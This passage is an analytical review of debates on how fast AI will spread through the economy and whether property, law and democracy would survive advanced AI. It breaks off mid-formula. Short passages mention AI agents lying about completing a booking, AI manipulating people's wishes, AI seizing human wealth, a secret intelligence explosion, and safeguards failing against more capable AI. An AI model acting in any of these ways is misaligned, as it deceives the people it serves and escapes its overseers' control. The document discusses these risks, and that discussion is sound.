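Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate tasks rather than whole jobs. As it takes over some of a job's tasks, they expect the job to shift towards the rest, until most work consists of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, which changed people's jobs almost completely. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that future jobs will be radically different, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

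This account would fail if AI became so capable that people could no longer control it or add anything to its work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale, and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. In their view, people get most of their power from tools, and AI is one of those tools, so AI alone should be compared with people who use AI.

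"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI can far outperform people at tasks like chess, where speed of calculation is decisive, but argues that few real-world tasks are like that. A medical researcher, for instance, is limited mostly by a lack of knowledge that only experiments can provide. The paper predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

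The AI Futures Project responds by citing a parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues use similar reasoning to conclude that no machine could be larger than a person. Size has several dimensions too, but a jumbo jet is still larger than its pilot. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that comparing AI with people who use AI guarantees the conclusion, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. For years after the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer, he argued that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer. According to the essay, the human partner stopped contributing anything around 2013.

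The chess example shows that the human partner can become unnecessary, but chess is the kind of task that Narayanan and Kapoor exempt. The essay's protein example is more damaging to their argument. People had reached about 40 percent accuracy at predicting the shapes of proteins and seemed close to a limit. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then reached about 90 percent, which showed that the limit applied only to people.

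### How factories adopted electricity

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of slow diffusion. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, which drove every machine through belts. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was in use.

Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else. Creative Strategies' *AI Is Our Electricity Moment* recounts that this brought only modest gains, and that some observers concluded people had oversold electricity. The larger gains came when managers gave each workstation its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which meant new floor plans and new roles for workers and supervisors. Owners whose buildings and drive shafts were still sound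 had little reason to pay for these changes until the old equipment wore out.

*New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises David's figures. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Factories took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to get halfway to full electrification. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth in manufacturing rose by five percentage points. Over ten years, that makes productivity about 60 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

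A forty-year delay like electricity's, counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, would last until 2062. But part of electricity's delay came from building power stations and running wires to every factory, which has no counterpart today. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of students at an elite college, points out that people can use AI free of charge on devices they already own. Firms still have to rearrange their work, as the factories did, but a company's routines are easier to replace than a building, so forty years seems too long for office work.

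### How fast people are adopting AI

Surveys suggest that workers are adopting AI very fast. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40 percent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. The internet took about five years to reach the level that AI reached in two. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, but also that new technologies have been spreading faster over time, so some of AI's speed is part of that older trend.

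Companies were much slower to adopt AI. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that only a small minority of American firms had done so, mostly larger ones and those in fields such as information technology. Construction, wholesale trade and small businesses had barely started using it. The two findings are compatible because an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone, while a company has to choose a product, connect it to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

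In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours involved it. If 40 percent of workers accounted for all those hours, they each used it for an average of half an hour to three and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Narayanan's slides give the resulting gain in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people got a quarter more done while using AI.

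Narayanan and Kapoor complain in their guide that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but most of them may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Use rose quickly once ChatGPT began selecting the model automatically, which suggests that better product design can quickly remove some barriers to diffusion.

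They also give little weight to the statistic that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. ChatGPT is usually compared with services that faced obstacles to fast growth, such as Instagram, which is not much use until your friends join, and Netflix, which charged a subscription. Two months is also far too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend heavily on the question asked. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things, and neither shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of AI.

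Narayanan and Kapoor once attributed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but they have changed their minds. In the 1990s, people waited for computers to become affordable and tried the internet at work or at a friend's house before paying for it. New AI features reach everybody at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk given to intellectual historians in November 2026 and published by How to Think About Technology, goes further and calls the adoption of generative AI entirely normal, even boring.

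*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the adoption figures fit more than one explanation. Firms may be slow to make use of AI, or they may be at the start of a productivity J-curve, in which output per hour stagnates or dips while firms spend time and money reorganising, then rises once the new methods work. Both explanations also fit the first forty years of electricity use.

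### Who adopts AI first

The AI Futures Project thinks the speed of change will depend on the boldest users, so average adoption is the wrong thing to measure. It thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its own models for research, and its staff are unusually good at using them. The hours people spend with AI may not matter much either, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon is important to the economy.

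In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan from April 2025, Cotra says their disagreement involves two different questions, how long AI would take to replace the last human worker and how soon its first explosive consequences could arrive. Replacing the last worker would take a long time, because the most cautious doctors, lawyers and regulators would delay it. Explosive consequences could arrive much sooner, especially harmful ones, because criminals would use AI without waiting for approval. Cotra worries that AI companies might put little effort into products and use AI mostly to develop better AI, so that the rest of the world would notice little until very capable systems suddenly appeared.

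Both can be right, since they are talking about different things. National income depends on what hospitals, shops and builders do, and a few enthusiastic users cannot raise it much. But the speed of AI research depends on a handful of companies, and at least one of them, Anthropic, already uses AI heavily in its research. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore delay AI's economic effects but not necessarily its development. Narayanan disagrees because he thinks AI has to learn from being used. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the normal-technology thesis, raises the same possibility in its subtitle, that AGI cannot be developed in an ivory tower.

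### AI that installs itself

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the view that advanced AI could help with its own adoption by adapting to each organisation, learning on the job and solving the problems that hold up its use. Earlier technologies could not do this. An electric motor could not redesign a factory or teach its workers a new routine. If the view is right, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI would spread.

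Current practice only partly supports this. Installing AI still takes people. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its systems to their work. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies have accepted the need for slow, practical work on adoption. But those engineers mostly write software and study how a business operates, which advanced AI could, by definition, do itself.

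How much time this would save depends on which steps take longest. Suppose a hospital needs one year to connect an AI system to its records, two years to train the staff, three to reorganise its departments and four to satisfy regulators and insurers. If AI did the first two jobs instantly and halved the time for reorganisation, the total would fall from ten years to five and a half. A new clinic designed around AI would have no departments to reorganise, so it would need only the four years for approvals. An accounting firm that needed no new approvals might be ready within months.

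Self-installing AI would probably shorten the delays a lot in lightly regulated office work and much less in medicine or transport. New firms could also overtake old ones that refused to change, whereas in David's example most of the benefit came only after new factories were built. The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligent AI to help persuade officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI are, and should be, outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their point applies to a five-year drug trial, but not to an official taking six months to read a form.

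### Is "normal" the right word?

The guide concedes that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, though Narayanan and Kapoor feared it would not make clear that they were rejecting the treatment of AI as an exception. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan compares AI's likely effects to those of electricity or the industrial revolutions. Mounk replies that change on that scale still feels abnormal, even if it takes decades.

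*AI is not normal technology* accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about slow institutions, and concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. Earlier tools helped people think, while AI does some of the thinking itself, so even a slow transition could lead to an outcome that no earlier technology has produced. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the same objection about jobs. When machines replaced physical labour, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear where they would move if AI replaced that too.

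Narayanan's own expectations make the word "normal" harder to defend. Cotra asked him about a world in which every company must let AI make its decisions to stay competitive, and human chief executives are in charge only on paper. He replied that we are "definitely headed for that world", though gradually, over decades. He compared running a company without such AI to running one without the internet, which would be absurd today. But companies don't hand their strategy decisions to the internet. If rivals would ruin any executive who overruled the AI, people would keep the legal power to control the AI but lose much of the practical power. One reply in the discussion of the misnomer is that executives could instead rely on many narrow systems, so that they at least wouldn't depend on one general machine.

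A change as large as the Industrial Revolution is a transformation even if it takes fifty years. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is therefore a good argument against forecasts that AI will transform the economy in two or three years, but it gives little support to the view that the world in 2076 will resemble today's.

### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In a joint statement published in Asterisk that November, they agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that if it did arrive within a decade, the result would not be normal.

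They expected AI's abilities to be uneven in the meantime. AI systems might beat the best experts on all the usual benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail at everyday errands at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might book you an inconvenient flight to Paris but wouldn't book you one to London by mistake. An AI system might make that mistake, or give up halfway and lie about having made the booking.

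Several of their shared recommendations concern safety:

- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that its behaviour may not match what its developers intended.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- AI companies should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company without outsiders knowing.

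They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its weaknesses by using it.

The remaining disagreements are mostly about strong AGI. When the statement appeared, the three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than they had said in April. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think people can control AI with outside safeguards even if nobody solves alignment, the problem of making AI's behaviour match human intentions. The *AI 2027* authors expect such safeguards to fail once AI becomes much more capable than people.

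### What would prove the thesis wrong

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for transformative AI, and guesses from their comparison with early industrialisation that they have 50 to 100 years in mind. The guide replies that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only to people who already expect AI to determine the future. It also advises readers not to change their view of the thesis after a disappointing model or a breakthrough, because the thesis is about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be entirely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better successor.

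Narayanan told Cotra it would be a big shift if a general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights without special preparation, well enough that people like him wanted to use it. He would find it convincing even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, since he expects costs to fall. He would also take notice if developers could create a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in the laboratory.

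*AI is not normal technology* says that by 2026 many people were letting AI answer their emails and messages unsupervised. That meets part of the test, though answering routine messages requires less reliability than spending money. In his July keynote, Narayanan still called the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

There is more evidence against the predictions about forecasting and persuasion. *AI is not normal technology* cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20 percent behind superforecasters, the people with the best records. If the trend continues, the models will draw level by mid-2027. That would not quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple tools,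 but another year or two of progress at that pace would. On persuasion, the essay cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, now an old model, was usually more persuasive than human debaters when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. This result makes it hard to believe that human persuaders are near the limit, though winning a debate is not the same as getting people to act against their own interests.

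Both camps underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a joint statement, they predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year of the statement, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction has already failed. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, one of the benchmarks they thought AI might master by 2027 or 2028, also rose at least as fast as they expected.

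These results measure what AI can do, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning they are weak evidence of how fast it will spread. Cotra proposed a test that does bear on adoption, which is whether outsiders who could see inside AI companies would find AI systems quickly gaining broad authority, leading teams and moving large sums of money. Narayanan answered that such a finding would substantially change his views. Claude does a growing share of the research at Anthropic, which fits part of that description, but this is one company and one kind of work, and people still supervise Claude. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from August 2026 that concludes from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

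## Whether property, law and politics would carry over

A company can hand most of its decisions to AI while its shares, contracts and legal duties stay formally the same. Many forecasts therefore combine advanced AI with familiar institutions. In these forecasts, machines do the work, shareholders collect the profits, courts enforce contracts, and voters elect governments that tax the winners and support everybody else. They treat AI as a change in production alone, as does the forecast that AGI will solve cultivated meat but still face today's regulators. If they are right, payroll taxes might disappear, but most of the legal and political order would remain.

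### A future that belongs to today's shareholders

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) examine what such a forecast would mean for inequality. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as long as machines needed workers, saving by the rich lowered the return on capital and raised wages. They argue that if machines needed no workers, this check on inequality would end, and capital's share of income, historically between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, would rise to 100 percent.

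The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel think the income figure might settle at about 0.95 after full automation if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

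Inequality would keep growing if some people saved more than others. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year, and one family reinvests 90 percent of its income while an equally rich family reinvests 50 percent. The first family's fortune grows by 18 percent a year and the second's by 10 percent. After 30 years the first family is eight times as rich as the second, and after a century more than 1,100 times. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could prevent this. Such a tax would be hard to enforce, because factories that need no workers can move almost anywhere.

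### Why owners might keep what they have

People don't have to be useful to own things. A tenant farmer owes rent even to a landlord who does no farming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, applies the same reasoning to AI. People own the capital today, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can quickly make more AI systems, and competition may push those wages down to what it costs to run the hardware. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

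Competition does not obviously force owners to give anything away either. An owner could let AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. According to the notes, wages will disappear and wealth will become very concentrated, but it will probably stay in human hands.

Lawyers are already designing rules to keep people in charge of AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI systems act through a special kind of company, the A-corp, which has human owners. But it also suggests that an owner might offer a successful AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals. AI systems could then accumulate wealth.

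### Why a title deed might not be enough

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz replied that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but that they had left several premises unstated. These are that people survive, remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly, even though the machines are far more intelligent than they are; that governments can still collect taxes; and that courts respect private property even if investors own galaxies, as Trammell and Patel imagine they eventually will. Mowshowitz thinks this combination is so unlikely that inequality among people would not be the main problem.

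Mowshowitz poses a dilemma about whether AI systems could own property. If they could, the AI systems that reinvested for themselves would be the best investors and would end up owning nearly everything, even if nobody robbed a human owner. If they could not, they would find it hard to do business, and the system of property might stop working. The second half of the dilemma seems weaker, since a fund manager can trade billions that belong to other people. Mowshowitz also thinks AI systems might eventually seize people's wealth while respecting one another's, as rulers have often done to groups that were rich but powerless.

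The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit makes a more general complaint in *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), that economists usually take property rights as given. In practice, Kulveit writes, owning something often means that a state or a company has recorded it in a database. The record is worth something only while the state can detect violations and has the force and the will to act against them. Communist and colonial governments have cancelled such claims without using AI.

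Kulveit thinks other basic concepts may fail too. Economists distinguish capital, which people own, from labour, which nobody can own. AI systems could multiply like machines but learn and make decisions like workers, and in slave economies it was already unclear whether an enslaved person counted as capital or labour. Economists also assume that people know roughly what they want. Much more capable AI might be able to change adults' minds the way parents can usually change a five-year-old's, by explaining, distracting or manipulating. A person could then legally own a fortune while AI advisers shaped all their wishes about how to spend it.

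To show how fragile such forecasts are, Kulveit imagines one that rests on ten assumptions, each 60 percent likely to be right and each able to overturn the result if wrong. Such a forecast would hold only 0.6 percent of the time. But this calculation treats the assumptions as independent, and they are not. A country that kept control of its AI would probably also keep its courts and tax office. One commenter also asked for clear examples of models that fail for Kulveit's reasons, and doubted that AI consumers or changeable preferences would undermine predictions of explosive growth or a fall in labour's share of income.

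Still, Kulveit's point about enforcement shows where the two sides differ. When a court orders an eviction today, a human officer carries it out. If machines did this, the security of property would depend on how reliably they obeyed the court. The case for continued ownership therefore depends on somebody having solved the problem of controlling AI, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* openly assumes.

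### How people could lose influence while keeping their rights

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In their account, governments and companies serve people partly because of explicit pressures such as elections, boycotts and strikes. They also depend on people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gave even dictatorships a reason to build schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, such investment helped bring about democracy two generations later.

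AI would first weaken these reasons in the economy. To stay competitive, companies would have to let AI make their decisions, as in the future Cotra described to Narayanan. Workers would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make companies even more dependent on AI. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

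The state would change in a similar way:

- **Taxes.** A government that lived on AI profits would lose less revenue if its citizens were badly educated, ill or unwilling to cooperate.
- **Force.** Police and soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while a crowd brings down the government. Automated forces might do neither, and better surveillance could stop protests before they began.
- **Law.** If AI drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might need AI to understand their own rights, and politicians might need it to know what they were voting for.

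People would presumably notice and try to use one institution to repair another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could backfire. If voters respond to lost wages by having the state pay everybody an income, the state gains economic power over citizens who have just lost their own economic power over it. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of those profits lobbying for more automation.

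People might keep voting in either of two outcomes. In the milder one, they live well but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The mechanism therefore depends on AI coming to do nearly all human work. If progress stalled while companies still needed many people, those people would keep some of their leverage.

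*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes a different step, the claim that leaders would lose power too. It accepts that governments may stop caring about citizens whose work has no value, but argues that there is no apparent reason for presidents and the heads of AI companies to lose power if their AI is truthful and does what they want. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to avoid competition that would leave them all powerless, and their AI could warn them. The notes therefore guess that a world in which everybody loses power, even though developers have solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Most citizens might be little better off if a few dozen people kept power than if machines took it from everyone.

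### What oil states show

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. In 1970 the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the term "rentier state" for a country that relies on income from a natural resource. A ruler with oil money needs little tax revenue and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a preview of governments that rely on income from AI. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, takes its name from this comparison.

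*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That overstates poverty in Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to give citizens public jobs, subsidies and free health care. The main thing those citizens have lacked is a say in how their country is run, which is closer to the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

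Norway has even more oil revenue per person and remains a democracy. It puts its oil profits into a national investment fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens (*Resolving the automation paradox*, 2026). Kuwait is a less clear exception. When the Carnegie Endowment (2008) examined it, its dependence on oil was rising, which the theory predicted would deepen autocracy, but it had an elected parliament that could question ministers and force them out. In May 2024, however, the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution.

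The order of events may explain much of the difference. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) uses a formal model to argue that leaders who face few limits before a resource boom have little incentive to accept any afterwards. Norway found oil in 1969, more than half a century after it adopted universal suffrage, so its politicians had to win elections to decide how to spend the money. By this reasoning, today's democracies are in a good position if they set the rules before AI profits replace taxes on wages, and a much worse one if they wait.

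But Norway is only a partial test. Most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their earnings, and the country still needs them as nurses, officials and soldiers. Its experience shows that a democracy can survive large unearned revenues, but doesn't show whether one can survive once its citizens are no longer needed. The autocracies are an imperfect guide too, because even the richest oil monarchy needs people to staff its police. AI could remove even that need. It would also be harder to tax than oil, since AI businesses, unlike oilfields, can move to countries with lower rates.

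### Which defences depend on human work

Industrialisation is the best historical evidence for continuity. The American constitution of 1787 is still in force, and Britain kept the same Parliament and courts as it industrialised. But politics and property law did change. Britain extended the vote to working men in stages between 1867 and 1918, and both countries abolished a category of property when they freed enslaved people. Britain compensated the slaveholders, while the United States paid hardly any of them.

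*Understanding AI as a social technology*, from the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes the whole period as a long upheaval that has never ended. In Farrell's account, markets and bureaucracies are vast, inhuman systems that people have learned to live among. This makes it easier to believe that societies could absorb AI, but the earlier systems still ran on human effort when societies absorbed them. Trammell and Patel cite an argument that democracy spread because factories gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If so, the survival of elections through industrialisation is weak evidence that they would survive the loss of that power. The survival of property is somewhat stronger evidence that property would carry over, because British landowners kept their estates for centuries before most workers could vote.

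Another defence is to build AI systems that obey the law. Robot soldiers could refuse unlawful orders, as human soldiers might, and perhaps more reliably. This defence doesn't depend on human labour being worth anything, but it does require developers to make AI that follows the law even against its owner's wishes, and governments to buy it. It would also protect only what the law protects. If a legislature took away rights by a valid vote, law-abiding AI would enforce the new statute. Kulveit and colleagues warn that societies could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

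Powerful people also have their own reasons to preserve the rules. A billionaire who helps the government confiscate small savings has reason to fear that his own fortune will be next. That motive would remain after paid work ended, but it protects owners better than voters, and large owners better than small ones. For example, it could preserve the stock market in a country where elections no longer mattered.

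Trammell and Patel offer a stranger defence. People can have power because production needs them, but also because they could cause enough damage to make others listen. AI may spread that ability widely, for instance by making it easier to create biological weapons. Trammell and Patel do not want anyone to blackmail society with a virus, but they hope people can find a deliberate way to share power once work no longer spreads it as a side effect, just as people with desk jobs go to the gym. Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit that relying on the threat of damage would fail, because people's share of useful force would shrink along with their share of everything else. A government with automated defences and good surveillance could probably stop most human threats, so voting rights look like a better basis for people's power than the ability to cause damage.

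Some economists doubt that human work would ever lose its value, because of comparative advantage. Even a worker who is worse at everything can earn a living by doing the tasks where the gap is smallest, since the better worker is busy elsewhere. But Kulveit points out that a company that is short of AI can start another copy. It would then pay a person no more than the cost of that copy, which might be thousands of times lower than the minimum wage. In Restrepo's model, where labour's share of income vanishes, wages also settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. People might still earn something, or even a good deal if computing power stayed expensive, but a strike would threaten only a tiny part of the economy.

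### What could change at two percent growth

Workers can lose bargaining power even if the economy grows no faster and the unemployment rate stays the same. If AI could do a job for slightly less than the current wage, an employer could use that in pay talks without replacing anyone. Pay would not necessarily fall everywhere. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, a technology that lowered labour's share of income would raise wages. Workers could therefore become richer while employers and governments came to need them less.

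Tax revenue could also shrink while growth stayed normal. Payroll taxes would fall along with earnings, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they fund the very programmes that could support displaced workers. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, adds that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital. Suppose a government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of profits:

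| | Labour earns 60% of GDP | Labour earns 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 18% of GDP | 3% of GDP |
| Revenue from profits | 6% of GDP | 13.5% of GDP |
| Total revenue | 24% of GDP | 16.5% of GDP |
| Workers' part of the total | 75% | 18% |

The government could restore its revenue by raising the tax on profits to about 23 percent, which is well within the range of existing taxes. But workers would then pay only an eighth of the total, so the government would not regain its old reason to care whether people can work.

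The meaning of work could also change at any growth rate. Anthropic expects that people may eventually work far less, or that work may come to mean something different. It proposes public spending on jobs in care and education, partly because some people value paid work for more than the income. It concedes that not everyone shares this view and that future generations may see it differently.

Other changes depend on fast growth. The wealth of the two families with different savings habits diverged so quickly because their capital earned 20 percent a year. At 5 percent, the thriftier family would be less than twice as rich after 30 years and about seven times as rich after a century, a gap that ordinary taxes could close. Fast growth also makes tax havens more dangerous. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors moved only their new investment out of a high-tax country, a low-tax rival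 would have twice as much capital in around a decade when returns are 5 percent, but in no more than a year when they are 100 percent.

Supporting everyone at little cost also depends on fast growth. Mowshowitz expects that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort because the economy would be so large. Suppose a basic income for everyone costs a fifth of today's GDP. If the economy grew by 20 percent a year, the same payments would cost about half a percent of GDP after 20 years. At 2 percent growth, they would still cost more than 13 percent, and the people who needed them would have less power to demand them than workers have now.

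## What forecasters expect and what the figures of 2026 show

Most economists who have put numbers on AI's effects expect growth much closer to 2 percent a year than to 20. The most detailed survey of their views is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050.

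The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for experience and location, but this made little difference.

Respondents also gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not anyone used AI for it.

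| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Nearly all such jobs that take five days; taxis that drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

The survey closed before most of 2026's acceleration in pretraining and the autumn's mathematical proofs, so economists might now think the rapid scenario more likely.

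The next table gives each group's median forecast of GDP growth, averaged over the five years to 2030 and to 2050.

| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

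The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth is a little above most official and private forecasts, which are around 2 percent through 2030. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they expect the economy in 2050 to be only 25 percent larger than in their central forecast. No group's median forecast was near explosive growth.

Total output would hide some of the change. In the rapid scenario, economists expect output per hour to grow by 4 percent a year by 2050, but they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 to 55 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

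The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the reasons economists gave for expecting so little. Many said that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, or the years it takes to build power stations and robot factories. Several noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

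These are good reasons to expect modest growth in 2030. They are less convincing for 2050 in the rapid scenario, where AI and robots would have been as cheap and reliable as people at most tasks for twenty years. Such systems would count as advanced AI, and physical work would no longer be much of a weak link. Yet economists expect generative AI to assist only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050 in that scenario. Either they think firms would decline to use cheaper AI and robots for decades, or they did not fully accept the scenario's assumptions.

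### Why the experts disagree

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. But Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy. The economists differed somewhat about capability too, with the middle half giving the rapid scenario a 6.7 to 20 percent chance.

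Their method separates two kinds of uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability of rapid progress, *R* the average growth expected in that case and *S* the average growth expected otherwise. The variance of growth, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread, is then

*p*(1 − *p*)(*R* − *S*)² + *pV*ᴿ + (1 − *p*)*V*ˢ,

where *V*ᴿ and *V*ˢ are the variances within the two cases. Somebody who knew for certain how capable AI would be could drop the first term, but the other two would remain.

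The economists' medians give rough sizes for the two terms. If *p* is 14 percent, *R* is 3.5 and the overall average is 2.5, then *S* is about 2.3 and the first term is 0.16. The typical economist thought that in the rapid scenario, growth in 2050 had an 80 percent chance of being between 1 and 7 percent. If that distribution is bell-shaped, the second term is 0.77, almost five times the first, even without counting uncertainty about the slower scenarios.

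The result probably understates how much of the economists' disagreement is about AI capability. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the forecasts extend to 2050. Two economists could both give rapid progress a 14 percent probability but expect very different AI by 2050, and the calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Depending on the question, between 11 and 21 percent of the economists' answers also implied impossible distributions for the slower scenarios.

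Even so, the survey weakens the argument that AI would transform the world once it could do most human work. Even assuming AI had that ability, many economists would still doubt that people would use it widely or that growth would speed up much.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic's research institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model that people with different expectations can use to compare them. The second author is the same Charles Jones who works on weak links. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in people thinking it important, though the most dramatic scenario does little to make AI look appealing.

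The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent have cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and the rest do jobs such as building, driving and cleaning. AI affects only cognitive work. The gain in total factor productivity is roughly

0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*,

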